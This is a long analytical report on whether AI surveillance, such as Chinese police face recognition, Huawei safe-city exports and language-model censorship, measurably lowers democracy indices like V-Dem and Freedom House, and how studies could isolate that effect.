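Beraja and colleagues searched almost three million government contracts signed between 2013 and 2019 for those won by 7,837 Chinese companies that make face recognition AI. About 28,000 of these contracts were with police and other public security agencies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

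The study measured unrest using 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports. Only about a quarter of these events were protests. The rest were demands, such as for a change of policy, and threats, such as to boycott.

When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of face recognition rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. That is roughly 0.7 extra contracts, compared with a quarterly average of 1.7. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, which suggests the police were mostly reacting to it.

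Some other local change, such as the closure of a large factory, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked for unrest that depended on the weather. They combined 18 weather measurements, including rain, thunder and visibility, with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. They then used LASSO, a statistical method that keeps only the most useful predictors, to select the combinations that best predicted local unrest. The weather gives police no direct reason to buy face recognition, so extra purchases after weather-related unrest are probably a response to the unrest.

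This method gave a larger estimate, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. But it splits the data at random, and the result depends on the split. Across 100 splits, the median estimate was 0.24. The study is therefore good evidence that unrest leads to purchases, but weaker evidence of how many purchases it causes.

It is harder to find out whether the purchases worked, because the police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore tested whether weather that usually goes with unrest had a smaller effect in prefectures that already had more police AI. Leaving out the control variables, their result is

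U = 0.918W − 0.008A − 0.227(W × A)

U is unrest, W is how favourable the weather is to unrest, and A is the number of police AI contracts signed by the end of the previous quarter. All three are measured in standard deviations from their averages. In a prefecture with an average number of contracts (A = 0), weather that is one standard deviation more favourable raises unrest by 0.918 standard deviations. In a prefecture one standard deviation above the average (A = 1), the same change in weather raises unrest by 0.918 − 0.227 = 0.691, about a quarter less.

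The reduction was more than half where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone had no such effect. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside public security had no clear effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments.

In the same equation, the effect of one more unit of AI is −0.008 − 0.227W, which is close to zero in a quarter with average weather (W = 0). The study therefore shows that police AI dampened surges of unrest, but not that it reduced total unrest. However, police buy AI in places where unrest is likely, which could hide a reduction in the total.

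Even the estimated effect on surges, 0.227 with a standard error of 0.115, is only just distinguishable from chance. Some protesters may also have moved to a neighbouring prefecture with less equipment, which would make AI look more effective in this comparison than it was.

Police departments that bought AI hired fewer people a year later, and a larger share of their recruits worked at desks. This is a small step towards the kind of government Davidson and his co-authors fear, one that needs fewer people to carry out its orders.

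The purchases also helped the companies. In the two years after its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 49%. Some of these were for commercial customers. The company also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Companies that won such contracts had not been growing faster beforehand, which supports the view that the contracts caused these gains.

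V-Dem and Freedom House scores could not have shown the effect on unrest, because the study relies on quarterly differences between prefectures.

### The world trade in surveillance AI

Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied exports of AI surveillance technology in the 2025 version of *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. They began with 1,300 sources used in a report by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and confirmed that 313 of them described an actual deal. They then searched company websites and news reports, and added companies from a financial database. Software extracted the details, and research assistants checked them.

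The dataset contains 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136. China had 250 export deals and the United States had 215. The dataset leaves out unannounced deals and counts a small installation the same as a national system. Prices are known for only about 5% of the deals.

The study's main results are for the 100 largest economies. In the table, "less democratic countries" are those that Beraja and colleagues class as autocracies or weak democracies.

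| Finding | Estimate | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| China is more likely to export surveillance AI than its exports of other advanced technology would suggest | 47 percentage points | Association |
| Less democratic countries are more likely to import it than their imports of other advanced technology would suggest | 3 percentage points | Association |
| China's exports of it favour less democratic countries | 22 percentage points | Association |
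| These countries are more likely to buy it from China in a year when unrest is one standard deviation higher | 7 to 10 percentage points | Probably causal |
| Electoral institutions declined more in those that bought more of it from China during high unrest | 0.53 to 0.70 points on an index | Association |

Less democratic countries have greater demand for surveillance AI only relative to their demand for other advanced technology. After adjusting for wealth and distance, they are about 4 percentage points less likely than mature democracies to import other kinds of advanced technology from a given country, but about as likely to import surveillance AI. Without any adjustment, mature democracies had more deals, with 18 per country compared with 8.5 for less democratic countries. Less democratic countries had more deals only with China, with 2.2 per country compared with 1.6.

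The comparison between technologies also mixes two kinds of data. Beraja and colleagues counted AI deals from announcements, because customs statistics have no category for AI, and took the figures for other technologies from customs records. Some of China's apparent advantage could come from its companies' eagerness to announce sales. American companies might also avoid publicizing sales to dictators, but leaving those companies out gave similar results.

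The link between unrest and imports is more convincing. Imports did not rise in the years before unrest, and the pattern did not appear in mature democracies or in imports from the United States. But the data are yearly, so they can't show whether the unrest or the purchase came first within a year. The quarterly data from China can show the order more precisely. The study of six AI systems that Bernard summarises is also consistent with the link, as a security crisis influenced the introduction of four of them. At least two of those four must have been outside China and Russia, so democracies may also buy such systems after a crisis, even if they don't buy them from China.

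### Did politics get worse in the countries that bought it?

Beraja and colleagues measured electoral institutions with NELDA, a dataset that covers, among other things, whether elections are fair and peaceful. They compared scores from around 2006 and around 2020 in 46 less democratic countries. Before any adjustments, scores fell about 0.56 points more in countries whose imports from China during high unrest were one standard deviation greater.

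On average, mature democracies score only 0.7 points higher on this index than the less democratic countries. A few AI deals seem unlikely to have caused a change four fifths that size, and Beraja and colleagues suggest instead that the imports and the decline both resulted from governments' efforts to tighten control. Imports of Chinese arms also rose in years of unrest, and AI imports from the United States were associated with a similar decline, though that estimate is less precise.

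The paper also defines high unrest inconsistently, as above the median in the text but as more than one standard deviation above the average in a note to the results. The second definition is stricter and would count far fewer purchases.

The study uses V-Dem only for its data on regime change. Among less democratic countries, 1 of the 21 that imported a lot of Chinese AI during high unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 that imported little. If imports made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 19% of the time. The study doesn't test whether V-Dem's or Freedom House's scores for surveillance, expression or privacy fell after a purchase, and NELDA's questions about elections wouldn't capture most of that harm.

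The July 2023 version of the paper (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) had the same number of deals and the same main estimates as the 2025 version. It found that less democratic countries favoured Chinese AI, but it did not compare their imports from all exporters together. The 2025 version added that comparison and the data on arms and regime change, but its causal claims were no stronger.

### Huawei and digital repression

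Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, sells "safe city" packages that include street cameras, face recognition and licence-plate recognition. Nobody knows exactly how many governments have bought them. Greitens (2020) reports that Huawei claimed more than 700 cities in over 100 countries and regions, several times as many as outside researchers had found. *Watching Huawei's Safe Cities*, from the American think tank CSIS, identified 73 agreements in 52 countries. Greitens thinks the true figure is somewhere in between, since Huawei has an incentive to exaggerate.

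*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, by Carter and Carter, studies Huawei's foreign projects more broadly. It uses records of 153 projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, worth about $1.6 billion. Telecommunications made up 90% of that value, so the study is mostly about networks and the equipment that monitors them. It can't isolate the effects of safe-city projects, let alone AI.

The study used generalized synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without Huawei. The method finds patterns in how digital repression changed over time in countries without Huawei projects. It then measures how closely each recipient followed those patterns before its first large project, and uses this to project the recipient's later scores. The estimated effect is the actual score minus the projected one.

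The table shows the results for projects worth at least $1 million. Carter and Carter reversed V-Dem's scales, so higher numbers mean more repression. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from their standard errors.

| V-Dem question | Effect in autocracies | Effect in democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Website blocking | 0.40 (0.22 to 0.58) | 0.08 (−0.02 to 0.18) |
| Internet shutdowns | 0.43 (0.23 to 0.63) | −0.13 (−0.39 to 0.14) |
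| Social media monitoring | 0.40 (0.07 to 0.72) | 0.20 (−0.06 to 0.47) |
| Arrests for political posts | 0.21 (0.06 to 0.36) | −0.18 (−0.52 to 0.16) |

These effects are sizeable. On website blocking, for instance, the average autocracy and the average democracy are 2.2 units apart, so an effect of 0.40 is almost a fifth of that gap. The effects generally took a year or two to appear and then lasted.

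Carter and Carter conclude that Huawei technology increased digital repression in autocracies but had no clear effect in democracies. The contrast is strong for shutdowns but weak for monitoring. The monitoring estimate for democracies is half the estimate for autocracies, and the ranges overlap a lot, so democracies may well have increased monitoring too.

A further analysis found that free media, the rule of law and an active civil society seemed to protect democracies. Where these were weak, governments with Huawei technology were more likely to shut down the internet or monitor social media. *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, a summary from Stanford's research centre CDDRL, points to India as an important case.

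V-Dem's experts clearly recorded a change after Huawei projects, but only on questions that the Liberal Democracy Index leaves out. Carter and Carter repeated the analysis with Freedom on the Net. In autocracies, obstacles to access and violations of user rights got worse after Huawei projects, and total scores fell. In democracies, total scores improved, as more people gained access to the internet and to a wider range of content.

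To test whether experts had simply assumed that Huawei's customers spy on people, Carter and Carter checked whether Chinese aid, weapons and official finance had the same apparent effect. These did not, so the experts were probably not reacting to China's presence in general. However, Huawei has a much worse reputation for surveillance than a Chinese road or hospital. Experts may have read that its engineers helped Ugandan police spy on the opposition politician Bobi Wine, and then suspected other governments that had bought from the company. The Freedom on the Net results don't rule this out, because Freedom House's analysts could have read the same stories.

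A government may also buy the equipment because it has already decided to become more repressive, and the method can't fully correct for a decision made shortly before the purchase. But many contracts are secret, so some countries in the comparison group probably had Huawei technology too. This would make the estimate smaller than the true effect.

### Studies that found little effect

Other studies suggest that exports of Chinese technology have done less political damage. Gagliardone (2020) examined trends in Chinese support for African communications, along with individual countries, and concluded that more Chinese financing had not made recipients more authoritarian. An Africa-only working paper by Carter and Carter, also titled *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, found more digital surveillance, shutdowns and targeted repression in autocracies, but a possible small reduction in human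 rights abuses in democracies.

These results can all be true. A government could monitor more people online without cancelling elections or closing courts, and an observer assessing its political system as a whole might see no change.

*Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), a thesis at the University of Chicago, tested whether Chinese surveillance exports reduce unrest in the countries that receive them. It found only limited support for this, and some signs that protest increases in the short term. Unrest may instead be leading to the imports, since Beraja and colleagues found that governments buy more surveillance AI in years of unrest. The thesis also used customs data, which have no separate category for AI, so its results may reflect the effects of surveillance equipment in general more than those of AI. It measured protest activity and did not test whether the indices registered a change.

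Research on individual countries gives more reason for concern. The Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, examined "smart city" surveillance in 11 African countries, all supplied by Chinese companies. It found that governments frequently used the systems against political opponents, peaceful dissidents and human rights activists, the South China Morning Post reports. The study shows that abuse is common, but not how much repression there would have been with older methods.

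CSIS points out that buyers' laws and institutions shape how they use the technology, and that several Western countries have also tried Huawei's safe city products. A study that only counts exports would treat all these buyers as equally dangerous.

### Does the surveillance actually work?

Steven Feldstein learned from interviews with security agency staff around the world that their agencies often overstate what their systems can do, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024). Such bluffing may deter protest, but it doesn't explain the Chinese results very well, because cameras, the visible part of a system, did not reduce surges of unrest on their own.

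Carter and Carter cite Feldstein's finding that several governments had trouble using the digital repression tools they had imported. In Uganda, the police asked Huawei's engineers for help operating spyware that was already on Bobi Wine's phone.

Even a fairly accurate system can perform badly when it searches for a few people in a large crowd. Suppose police want to find 100 protest organisers among a million metro passengers. Their system recognises 90% of the organisers and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other passengers. It produces 90 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so about 11 in 12 alerts are wrong. Police in a country with strong courts might soon stop using it, but police who don't mind arresting innocent people could act on every alert, and the errors would then make the system more frightening.

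Face recognition also needs a database to compare faces with. If the transport authority holds the camera footage, the interior ministry holds the identity photographs, and neither will share, better software adds little. *AI-tocracy* and the Huawei study both estimate average effects without measuring how well agencies share data, so those averages could combine large effects in a few well-organised places with almost none elsewhere.

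Surveillance did not prevent the 2022 protests against China's Covid lockdowns, even though China is better organised than most countries. Carrozza and colleagues describe how these protests grew over months and ended in the "white paper" protests, at which people openly criticised the national leadership. They argue that surveillance makes protests harder to organise but doesn't remove the reasons for them, such as unpaid wages and seized land.

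The rise in recorded dissent in China is compatible with the findings of *AI-tocracy*. Beraja and colleagues compared prefectures and removed any change common to the whole country. They would still find that AI worked if unrest rose everywhere but its surges were smaller in places with more police AI. They also say their findings don't mean China owes its stability mainly to AI.

AI can also create problems for an autocracy. Carrozza and colleagues point out that censors who delete a post after it has spread alert people that something important has happened. They also argue that people who know the government is watching and manipulating them may trust it less, and that lower trust is associated with more protest. This is plausible, but they don't estimate the size of the effect, which could well be smaller than the deterrent effect of the surveillance.

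A low surveillance score from V-Dem or Freedom House can't resolve these doubts, because it could reflect either an accurate system or an inaccurate one that the police use recklessly.

### Language models in censorship and propaganda

The main studies of AI surveillance don't cover language models. The unrest data in *AI-tocracy* end in 2020, the trade data in 2021 and the Huawei projects in 2017, all before ChatGPT's release.

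Most evidence about language models concerns how people use them or how the models behave. DeepSeek's censored answers, which Bernard mentions, and the posts written with ChatGPT for Ghana's ruling party are evidence that such censorship and propaganda exist. Neither case shows how many people changed their minds, or whether users who got an evasive answer found the information elsewhere.

An experiment could measure the effect of a censored chatbot by randomly assigning people to use either that chatbot or an uncensored one, then testing what they know. A study of AI propaganda should compare AI-written posts with posts written by people. If the AI-written posts are no more persuasive, their main advantage is cost, and a study would have to measure whether a campaign that can afford a hundred times as many posts reaches more readers.

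Monitoring is harder to study from outside, because the police don't publish what their software scans. But the method of *AI-tocracy* could work here too. If procurement records show when each city's police bought language models to search social media, researchers could test whether surges of unrest were smaller afterwards. The comparison cities would again need the same older tools, such as keyword filters and human censors.

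V-Dem and Freedom House do not score any of this separately. A further fall in Freedom on the Net's scores for online manipulation would not show whether AI or a larger staff of paid commentators was responsible.

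## Can AI's effect be separated from everything else that moves the scores?

AI's effect on a country's score is the difference between the score the country received and the score it would have received that year if its government had not used AI. Nobody can observe the second score, so researchers have to estimate it from other countries, other years or other parts of the same country.

Researchers also have to decide what "without AI" means. A government that couldn't buy face recognition might have hired 10,000 informers instead. AI's effect would then be the difference between how much face recognition and informers each reduce political freedom, which could be small even where repression is severe.

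### The United States in 2025

The United States' score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index fell 24%, from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, and its rank dropped from 20th to 51st out of 179 countries. AI use in the United States also grew quickly in 2025, so a chart of the two trends could make them look connected.

Nord and colleagues blame the fall on a concentration of power. They point out that President Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor issues. He also fired the independent inspectors general of at least 17 agencies. Staffan Lindberg, who led the research team, gives a similar account in the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies, with U.S. decline “unprecedented”*, and also mentions the intimidation of judges and attacks on the press and universities. Neither account lists AI as a cause.

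The table shows how the parts of the index changed. The starting year is 2023 or 2024, depending on the part.

| Part of the index | Before | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature's power over the executive | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Courts' power over the executive | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Equality before the law and individual liberty | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Freedom of association | 0.94 | 0.91 |
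| Clean elections | Not rated again | Not rated again |

The largest fall was in the legislature's power, and it is hard to see how AI could have made Congress stop questioning the president. AI also spread in most other countries in 2025, but 175 of the 179 countries had no statistically significant change in this index, according to a commentary printed with the report by four of V-Dem's five principal investigators. A new administration in Washington explains the timing much better than AI does. AI could still have done some harm, since a small effect could easily be hidden in such a large fall.

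V-Dem's formulas give a rough upper limit on how much AI could have lowered the US score by reducing freedom of expression. If freedom of expression had stayed at 0.94, the 2025 score would have been about 0.67 instead of 0.57. The score was 0.79 in 2023, so more than half of the decline since then would remain unexplained even if AI had caused the entire loss of free expression. If AI had caused a tenth of that loss, it would account for about 0.01 points of the decline, well below the 0.054 standard deviation that V-Dem publishes for the US score as its measure of coding uncertainty.

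The next release, due in March 2027, will be harder to interpret. V-Dem's experts rate most aspects of elections only in election years, so the 2025 score still relies on their ratings of the 2024 election. The next release will include their ratings of the November 2026 midterms. If those ratings are lower, the index will fall for 2026, although some of the damage may have happened in 2025. A researcher could then wrongly attribute that earlier damage to an AI system that started in 2026.

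### Governments that buy surveillance were already different

Comparing countries that adopted AI surveillance with countries that didn't gives

observed gap = effect of AI on the adopters + gap that would have existed anyway

Suppose scores fall by 0.06 among adopters and by 0.02 elsewhere, a gap of 0.04. If the adopters would have lost 0.05 without AI, then AI caused only 0.01 of the gap, and the other 0.03 would have appeared anyway.

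One reason for such a gap is reverse causation, in which political decline leads to the purchase. A president who has decided to jail opponents may then buy software to find them. A country's politics can also affect which products it can buy. Beraja and colleagues note that IBM has banned exports of its surveillance AI to some countries because of their regime type.

Another reason is confounding, in which a third factor causes both the purchase and the decline. Mass protests may lead a government to buy cameras and, separately, to ban opposition parties. Beraja and colleagues suggest this kind of explanation for their results on electoral institutions.

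Confounding can also make AI look harmless. If a new government buys face recognition while it frees political prisoners and reopens newspapers, the country's score will probably rise anyway.

### Comparison countries that also have AI

A comparison works best when one group uses AI and the other doesn't, but few countries are likely to stay without it. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how AI reduces the cost and labour of surveillance, and how the international market for it is not limited to historically authoritarian governments. A police force can also download a language model without signing a contract that researchers might find.

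Suppose every country uses AI, and it lowers scores by 0.04 in countries that use it heavily and by 0.02 in countries that use it lightly. Comparing the two groups gives an effect of 0.02, half the actual drop in the heavy-use countries. If every country used AI equally, the comparison would show no effect, however large the harm.

Incomplete records cause a similar error. Beraja and colleagues counted announced deals, which don't include systems that a government builds itself. They found that countries without domestic investment in AI import more of the technology from China. A government with a strong AI industry at home may therefore import little and look like a non-adopter.

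If 20% of recorded adopters don't use the technology, and 20% of recorded non-adopters secretly do, the measured gap between the two groups shrinks to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of the true effect. An effect of 0.05 would look like 0.03. A researcher would need almost three times as many countries to detect the smaller gap equally well.

AI's effects also cross borders. A government can use AI to write propaganda in a neighbour's language or to identify exiles who criticise it from abroad. If the neighbour's politics suffer, its score may fall even though its own government hasn't adopted AI. That again makes the gap in scores between adopters and non-adopters too small. A researcher could partly correct for this by recording how exposed each country is, for example through a shared language or a large exile community, but such measures are crude.

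### When experts rate both the cause and the outcome

There are few records of AI use, so a study might measure surveillance with V-Dem's own question about social media monitoring. The answers could predict V-Dem's democracy scores simply because V-Dem's experts rate both. An expert who has become more pessimistic about a government may lower its ratings for monitoring, free discussion and the courts in the same year.

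Suppose real changes in monitoring and in democracy are unrelated, but shared errors of this kind make up 20% of the variation in each measured change. The measured changes will then have a correlation of 0.2. With 179 countries, any correlation above about 0.15 is statistically significant, so the study would report a link that doesn't exist.

The problem is smaller when different people rate the cause and the outcome. Most V-Dem experts answer only a few questionnaires, so those who rate online monitoring may not be the ones who rate the courts. A researcher could also use V-Dem's file of individual ratings to divide each country's experts into two groups, taking ratings of the cause from one group and ratings of the outcome from the other. But that leaves two or three experts in each group, fewer than V-Dem recommends, and the two groups may have read the same news.

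Taking at least one of the two measures from outside V-Dem is safer, although the choice of source can change the result. Beraja and colleagues compared the Polity ratings with NELDA's data on elections and found a correlation of 0.35 across countries, but 0.18 when they looked only at changes within countries. Another source may therefore give a different answer because it measures something else, even if V-Dem's experts made no mistake.

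### How small an effect could a study find?

Suppose researchers solve all these problems and divide the world into 90 countries that adopted AI surveillance and 90 that didn't. They compare how the Liberal Democracy Index changed over five years. If s is the standard deviation of those changes, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

standard error = s × √(1/90 + 1/90) = 0.149s

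A study has an 80% chance of finding an effect at the usual 5% significance level when the true effect is about 2.8 times the standard error.

The result depends on s, and the value of 0.06 is only an assumption. Calculating s for 2020 to 2025 from the country scores in V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2021* (2021) and in Nord and colleagues' report gives 0.092. That may be somewhat too high, because the scores come from different releases and so include V-Dem's revisions as well as political change.

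| Standard deviation of five-year changes | Standard error | Smallest effect found with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06, assumed | 0.009 | 0.025 |
| 0.06 of real change, plus coding error | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| 0.092, calculated from published scores | 0.014 | 0.038 |

The middle row includes random coding error. V-Dem's published standard deviations for 2025 average about 0.04 per country. If the errors in the two years are independent, the typical error in a change is 0.04 × √2, or 0.057. Combined with real changes of 0.06, this gives √(0.06² + 0.057²), or about 0.08. The errors are probably not fully independent, since many of the same experts rate both years, so the true figure should be lower. The bottom row needs no correction because published scores already contain the experts' errors.

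Averaging scores across 90 countries reduces random errors, but it doesn't remove a bias shared by many of the scores, such as the effect of experts' alarm about AI on how they rate the countries that use it.

An effect of 0.038 is large for a single technology. In the earlier invented example, a loss of 0.1 in freedom of expression lowered the democracy's liberal index by 0.036 and the autocracy's by less than 0.002. If half the adopting countries resembled that democracy and half resembled that autocracy, the average effect would be about 0.019. Detecting an effect of that size reliably would take about 370 countries in each group, and V-Dem rates only 179 in total.

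With 90 countries in each group, the chance of finding such an effect is about 28%. To reach statistical significance, an estimate would have to be at least 0.027, or 1.4 times the true effect. Small studies that report a significant harm from AI are therefore likely to exaggerate it.

Leaving out the harshest autocracies, whose scores have little room to fall, makes small effects harder to detect. The standard deviation of the changes was 0.04 among the 51 countries that scored below 0.20 in 2020, compared with 0.11 among the other 128. Comparing two groups of 64 from these 128 would raise the smallest detectable effect from 0.038, the figure for the full sample, to 0.052. Adjusting for other causes of change helps a little. If these explained a third of the variation in the full sample, the smallest detectable effect would fall from 0.038 to about 0.031.

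### Following countries before and after adoption

Studies of democracy scores usually follow many countries over time. *A Political Economy Definition of the Middle Class* (2025) applies a standard version to V-Dem's data, with five-year intervals. With AI use in place of the size of the middle class, the equation would be roughly

Dᵢₜ = ρDᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + βAᵢₜ + cᵢ + yₜ + eᵢₜ

D is the democracy score of country i in period t, A is its use of AI, and β is the effect of interest. The term with ρ accounts for the previous score. The country term c removes anything that stays constant, such as geography or a panel of experts that is always strict. The period term y removes anything that affects all countries equally, including a worldwide shift in experts' standards. It also removes any harm that AI does equally everywhere. The remaining variation, e, still includes cases like the president who attacks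 the courts and buys cameras in the same year. The data are also limited, since face recognition has been in wide use for only two or three five-year periods.

In an event study, researchers align countries by the year each one started using an AI system, then compare their scores before and after that year with those of countries that had not yet started. They have to assume that the two groups' scores would have followed parallel trends without the system. If the adopters' scores were already falling faster three years before adoption, that assumption is probably wrong.

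The comparison countries must not include earlier adopters. Suppose AI lowers a country's score by 0.01 every year once it is in use. Country A adopts it in 2018 and country B in 2022. In 2022 both scores fall by 0.01, so comparing B's change with A's gives an estimated effect of zero.

Parallel trends before adoption are reassuring but don't prove that the groups are comparable. A new leader may take office, decide to crush the opposition and buy surveillance AI within a few months, which leaves no earlier decline to detect. The test for earlier trends is also imprecise. With a standard error of 0.014, a difference of 0.02 before adoption could easily look like chance.

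### Changes in supply

Researchers could instead look for what economists call an instrument, something that changed governments' access to AI without otherwise affecting their politics. *AI-tocracy*, the study of Chinese police purchases, used the weather in a similar way, because it shifted unrest.

American companies' export policies may offer one way to separate AI's effect from other influences. Beraja and colleagues report that three of the 23 American companies in the trade data have restricted their sales. Microsoft, which in 2018 became the first to do so, banned sales to police departments, and Google banned all sales to governments. Countries that had relied on these companies may have adopted AI later than they otherwise would have. If so, a researcher could test whether their democracy scores fell less than other countries' scores.

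Using the bans to isolate AI's effect works only if they affected politics solely by limiting access to AI. It would fail if the bans coincided with sanctions or diplomatic pressure. IBM's ban is unsuitable because it depends directly on the type of regime. Buyers could also turn to one of the other 20 American companies or to a Chinese supplier. Beraja and colleagues conclude that restrictions on American exports don't explain the trade patterns they found, which suggests the bans had little effect on who bought what.

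A weak instrument also makes the estimate much less precise. Suppose the bans reduced adoption by 10 percentage points in the 90 countries most dependent on American suppliers. To get the effect of AI itself, the researcher has to divide the difference in scores by 0.1, which makes the standard error ten times larger. The smallest detectable effect would be 0.38, about as much as Tunisia's published score fell between 2020 and 2025, from 0.64 to 0.26.

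### Comparing places within one country

Cities and provinces within a country share a president, a constitution and a national press, so comparing them removes many of the differences that make comparisons between countries unreliable. *AI-tocracy* and Xu's study of the Golden Shield Project both compared places within China, which has more than 300 prefectures, more than the number of countries in V-Dem's data.

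Researchers still have to assume that the places that got the technology first weren't already heading for more repression, and that its effects stayed local. If activists move to the next city, or police everywhere can search the same database, the estimate will be wrong. Local studies also can't use V-Dem's national scores as their outcome, so they need other records, such as arrests or protests. An effect on arrests in a few cities doesn't show how much a national score should change.

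### Looking at single indicators

AI surveillance should affect freedom of discussion more than the legislature's power to investigate the government. Researchers could therefore choose a few indicators that AI is likely to change and others that it isn't. If freedom of discussion declines in countries that adopt AI surveillance but the legislature's power doesn't, a general move towards autocracy is a less convincing explanation.

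The comparison rests on the doubtful assumption that without AI, both kinds of indicator would have changed by similar amounts. Nord and colleagues find that media censorship worsened in 32 of the 44 autocratizing countries, while oversight of the executive weakened in 19. Autocratizing governments often attack free speech whatever technology they use, so the expected pattern could appear even if AI had no effect. The study would need to compare countries that adopted AI with similar countries that had not.

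Testing many indicators also produces false findings. If AI affected none of 20 indicators and the tests were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one looked significant at the 5% level. Researchers can reduce this risk by naming one main indicator in advance or using a stricter significance level.

### Registering predictions in advance

Before V-Dem publishes its scores for 2026 next March, researchers could publish a dated prediction of which indicators will fall and by how much, along with their method for testing it. This would stop them from choosing the most striking result afterwards. Registering a second prediction based only on each country's past scores, unrest and elections would also help. If knowing which governments use AI doesn't improve on that prediction, the case for an AI effect is weaker.

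Registering a prediction in advance doesn't remove confounding, because the prediction can come true for other reasons. Publishing the predictions could also bias the scores, since a V-Dem expert who reads that a country is likely to decline might rate it more harshly. The researchers should therefore deposit the list of countries privately and reveal it only after the scores are out.

### One complete study

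A study could combine several of these designs to answer a narrow question, such as whether people become less free to discuss politics when the police start using language models to search social media.

The researchers would compare governments that began using such a system between 2023 and 2027 with governments that invited bids for a similar system but then cancelled or postponed the purchase, for example because of a budget cut or a dispute between suppliers. Both groups wanted the technology, so they are more alike than buyers and non-buyers in general. All the governments should already have conventional monitoring, and their scores should have room to fall.

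Two researchers who had not seen the democracy scores would independently date each system's adoption, using contracts, court records and leaked documents. The main outcome would be V-Dem's indicator of freedom of discussion, and the comparison would be its indicator of oversight of the executive, which the software shouldn't affect. The researchers would register the plan, take every score from a single V-Dem release, and compare the five years before adoption with the three years after it. For systems adopted in 2027, they would have to wait for the release due in March 2031.

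Suppose each group had 40 governments, which is optimistic. Suppose also that three-year changes in the discussion indicator had a standard deviation of 0.4 on the measurement model's scale, an assumption to check against earlier data. The smallest detectable effect would then be 0.25. Carter and Carter estimated a larger effect, 0.40, for Huawei projects on social media monitoring in autocracies. The proposed study could therefore detect an effect of that size, which a study of the headline index might well miss.

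| Result among adopters, compared with the other group | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Discussion falls after adoption and oversight doesn't | The software reduced free discussion |
| Discussion and oversight both fall after adoption | A wider crackdown |
| Discussion was already falling faster before adoption | The government tightened control first |
| No clear difference | The effect is small, or the other group secretly uses similar software |

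The researchers should leave out of the comparison any purchase that a court or parliament cancelled, because that country probably had stronger institutions to begin with. Experts who had read about the new software might also lower their ratings for discussion but not for oversight, which would look like the result in the first row. To check for this, the researchers could separately examine systems that became public only years after the police began using them. If experts had already given the years of secret use lower ratings before the news came out, alarm about AI can't be the reason.

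## Which other measurements would catch what the indices miss?

The study proposed above needs the date when each police force started using its software, which the democracy indices don't include. Some of these dates are available in other data, which cover what a government has deployed, how it interferes with information, and what happens to people as a result.

### Deployment

Steven Feldstein's AI Global Surveillance Index, which draws on open sources such as news reports, is the best-known list of governments with AI surveillance. The first edition, which the Carnegie Endowment published in 2019 as *AI Global Surveillance Technology*, covered 176 countries. The latest version, *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* (Feldstein, 2022), covers 179 and lists 97 that use AI or big-data tools for public surveillance. It lists face recognition in 78 countries, data-driven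 policing in 69, "smart" or "safe" city platforms in 64 and social media surveillance in 38. It leaves out airport border controls and private uses, and does not separate legitimate uses from abuses.

The index counts a country as having face recognition whether it has a small trial or a national network, so it can't show a trial growing into a network. Its sources are also more likely to cover what outsiders can see. Journalists can photograph a camera but not software that reads social media, which may be why the social media category is the smallest.

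Secrecy can also distort comparisons between types of government. Feldstein (2022) notes in *Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance* that 52 of the 97 countries are democracies. If open sources revealed the tools in 90% of the democracies that have them but only 60% of the autocracies, the true numbers would be about 58 democracies and 75 autocracies.

Feldstein last updated his AI surveillance index in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Anyone who uses it as a current list will miss every government that has adopted AI surveillance since. The first edition also scores each country's political system by averaging its V-Dem, Freedom House and EIU scores, so that score can't serve as an independent check on any of them.

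Contracts give more precise dates. Beraja and colleagues used them to date Chinese police purchases to the quarter, but only up to 2019. Many governments publish tenders every day, so a researcher could continue such records at any time. But security agencies can often keep their contracts secret, and a general contract for cloud computing may include a language model without naming it. The count will also fall if a government stops publishing police tenders, which is when the public has most reason to worry.

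### Blocking, shutdowns and chatbots

Network tests can detect interference within hours or days. Volunteers in most countries run an app from the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI). The app tries to open listed websites and compares the results with those from an uncensored connection. The tests are automatic, but people choose the websites and decide where to run the app. Few volunteers live in the most closed countries, where running the app may be dangerous. The number of blocked connections can rise because volunteers have tested more sites, so researchers should track a fixed list of sites.

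IODA, a project at Georgia Tech, continuously monitors the internet for signs that whole networks have gone offline. It can detect an outage but not always its cause, which might be a government order or a damaged cable. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, investigates shutdowns and publishes an annual worldwide count, which depends on what qualifies as one shutdown. Iraq has repeatedly cut the internet for a few hours on exam days to stop pupils from cheating, so it could have more shutdowns in a year than Iran, which cut most people off for 88 days in a row. Multiplying the hours offline by the number of people affected would give a better measure.

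Chatbots need a different test, such as the one in *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues, 2025), which compared six models' ratings of press freedom in 180 countries with the World Press Freedom Index, an expert-based ranking. All six models rated most countries as less free than the index did, from 71% of countries for DeepSeek to 97% for ChatGPT. But DeepSeek scored China almost 20 points higher than the index did, on a 100-point scale.

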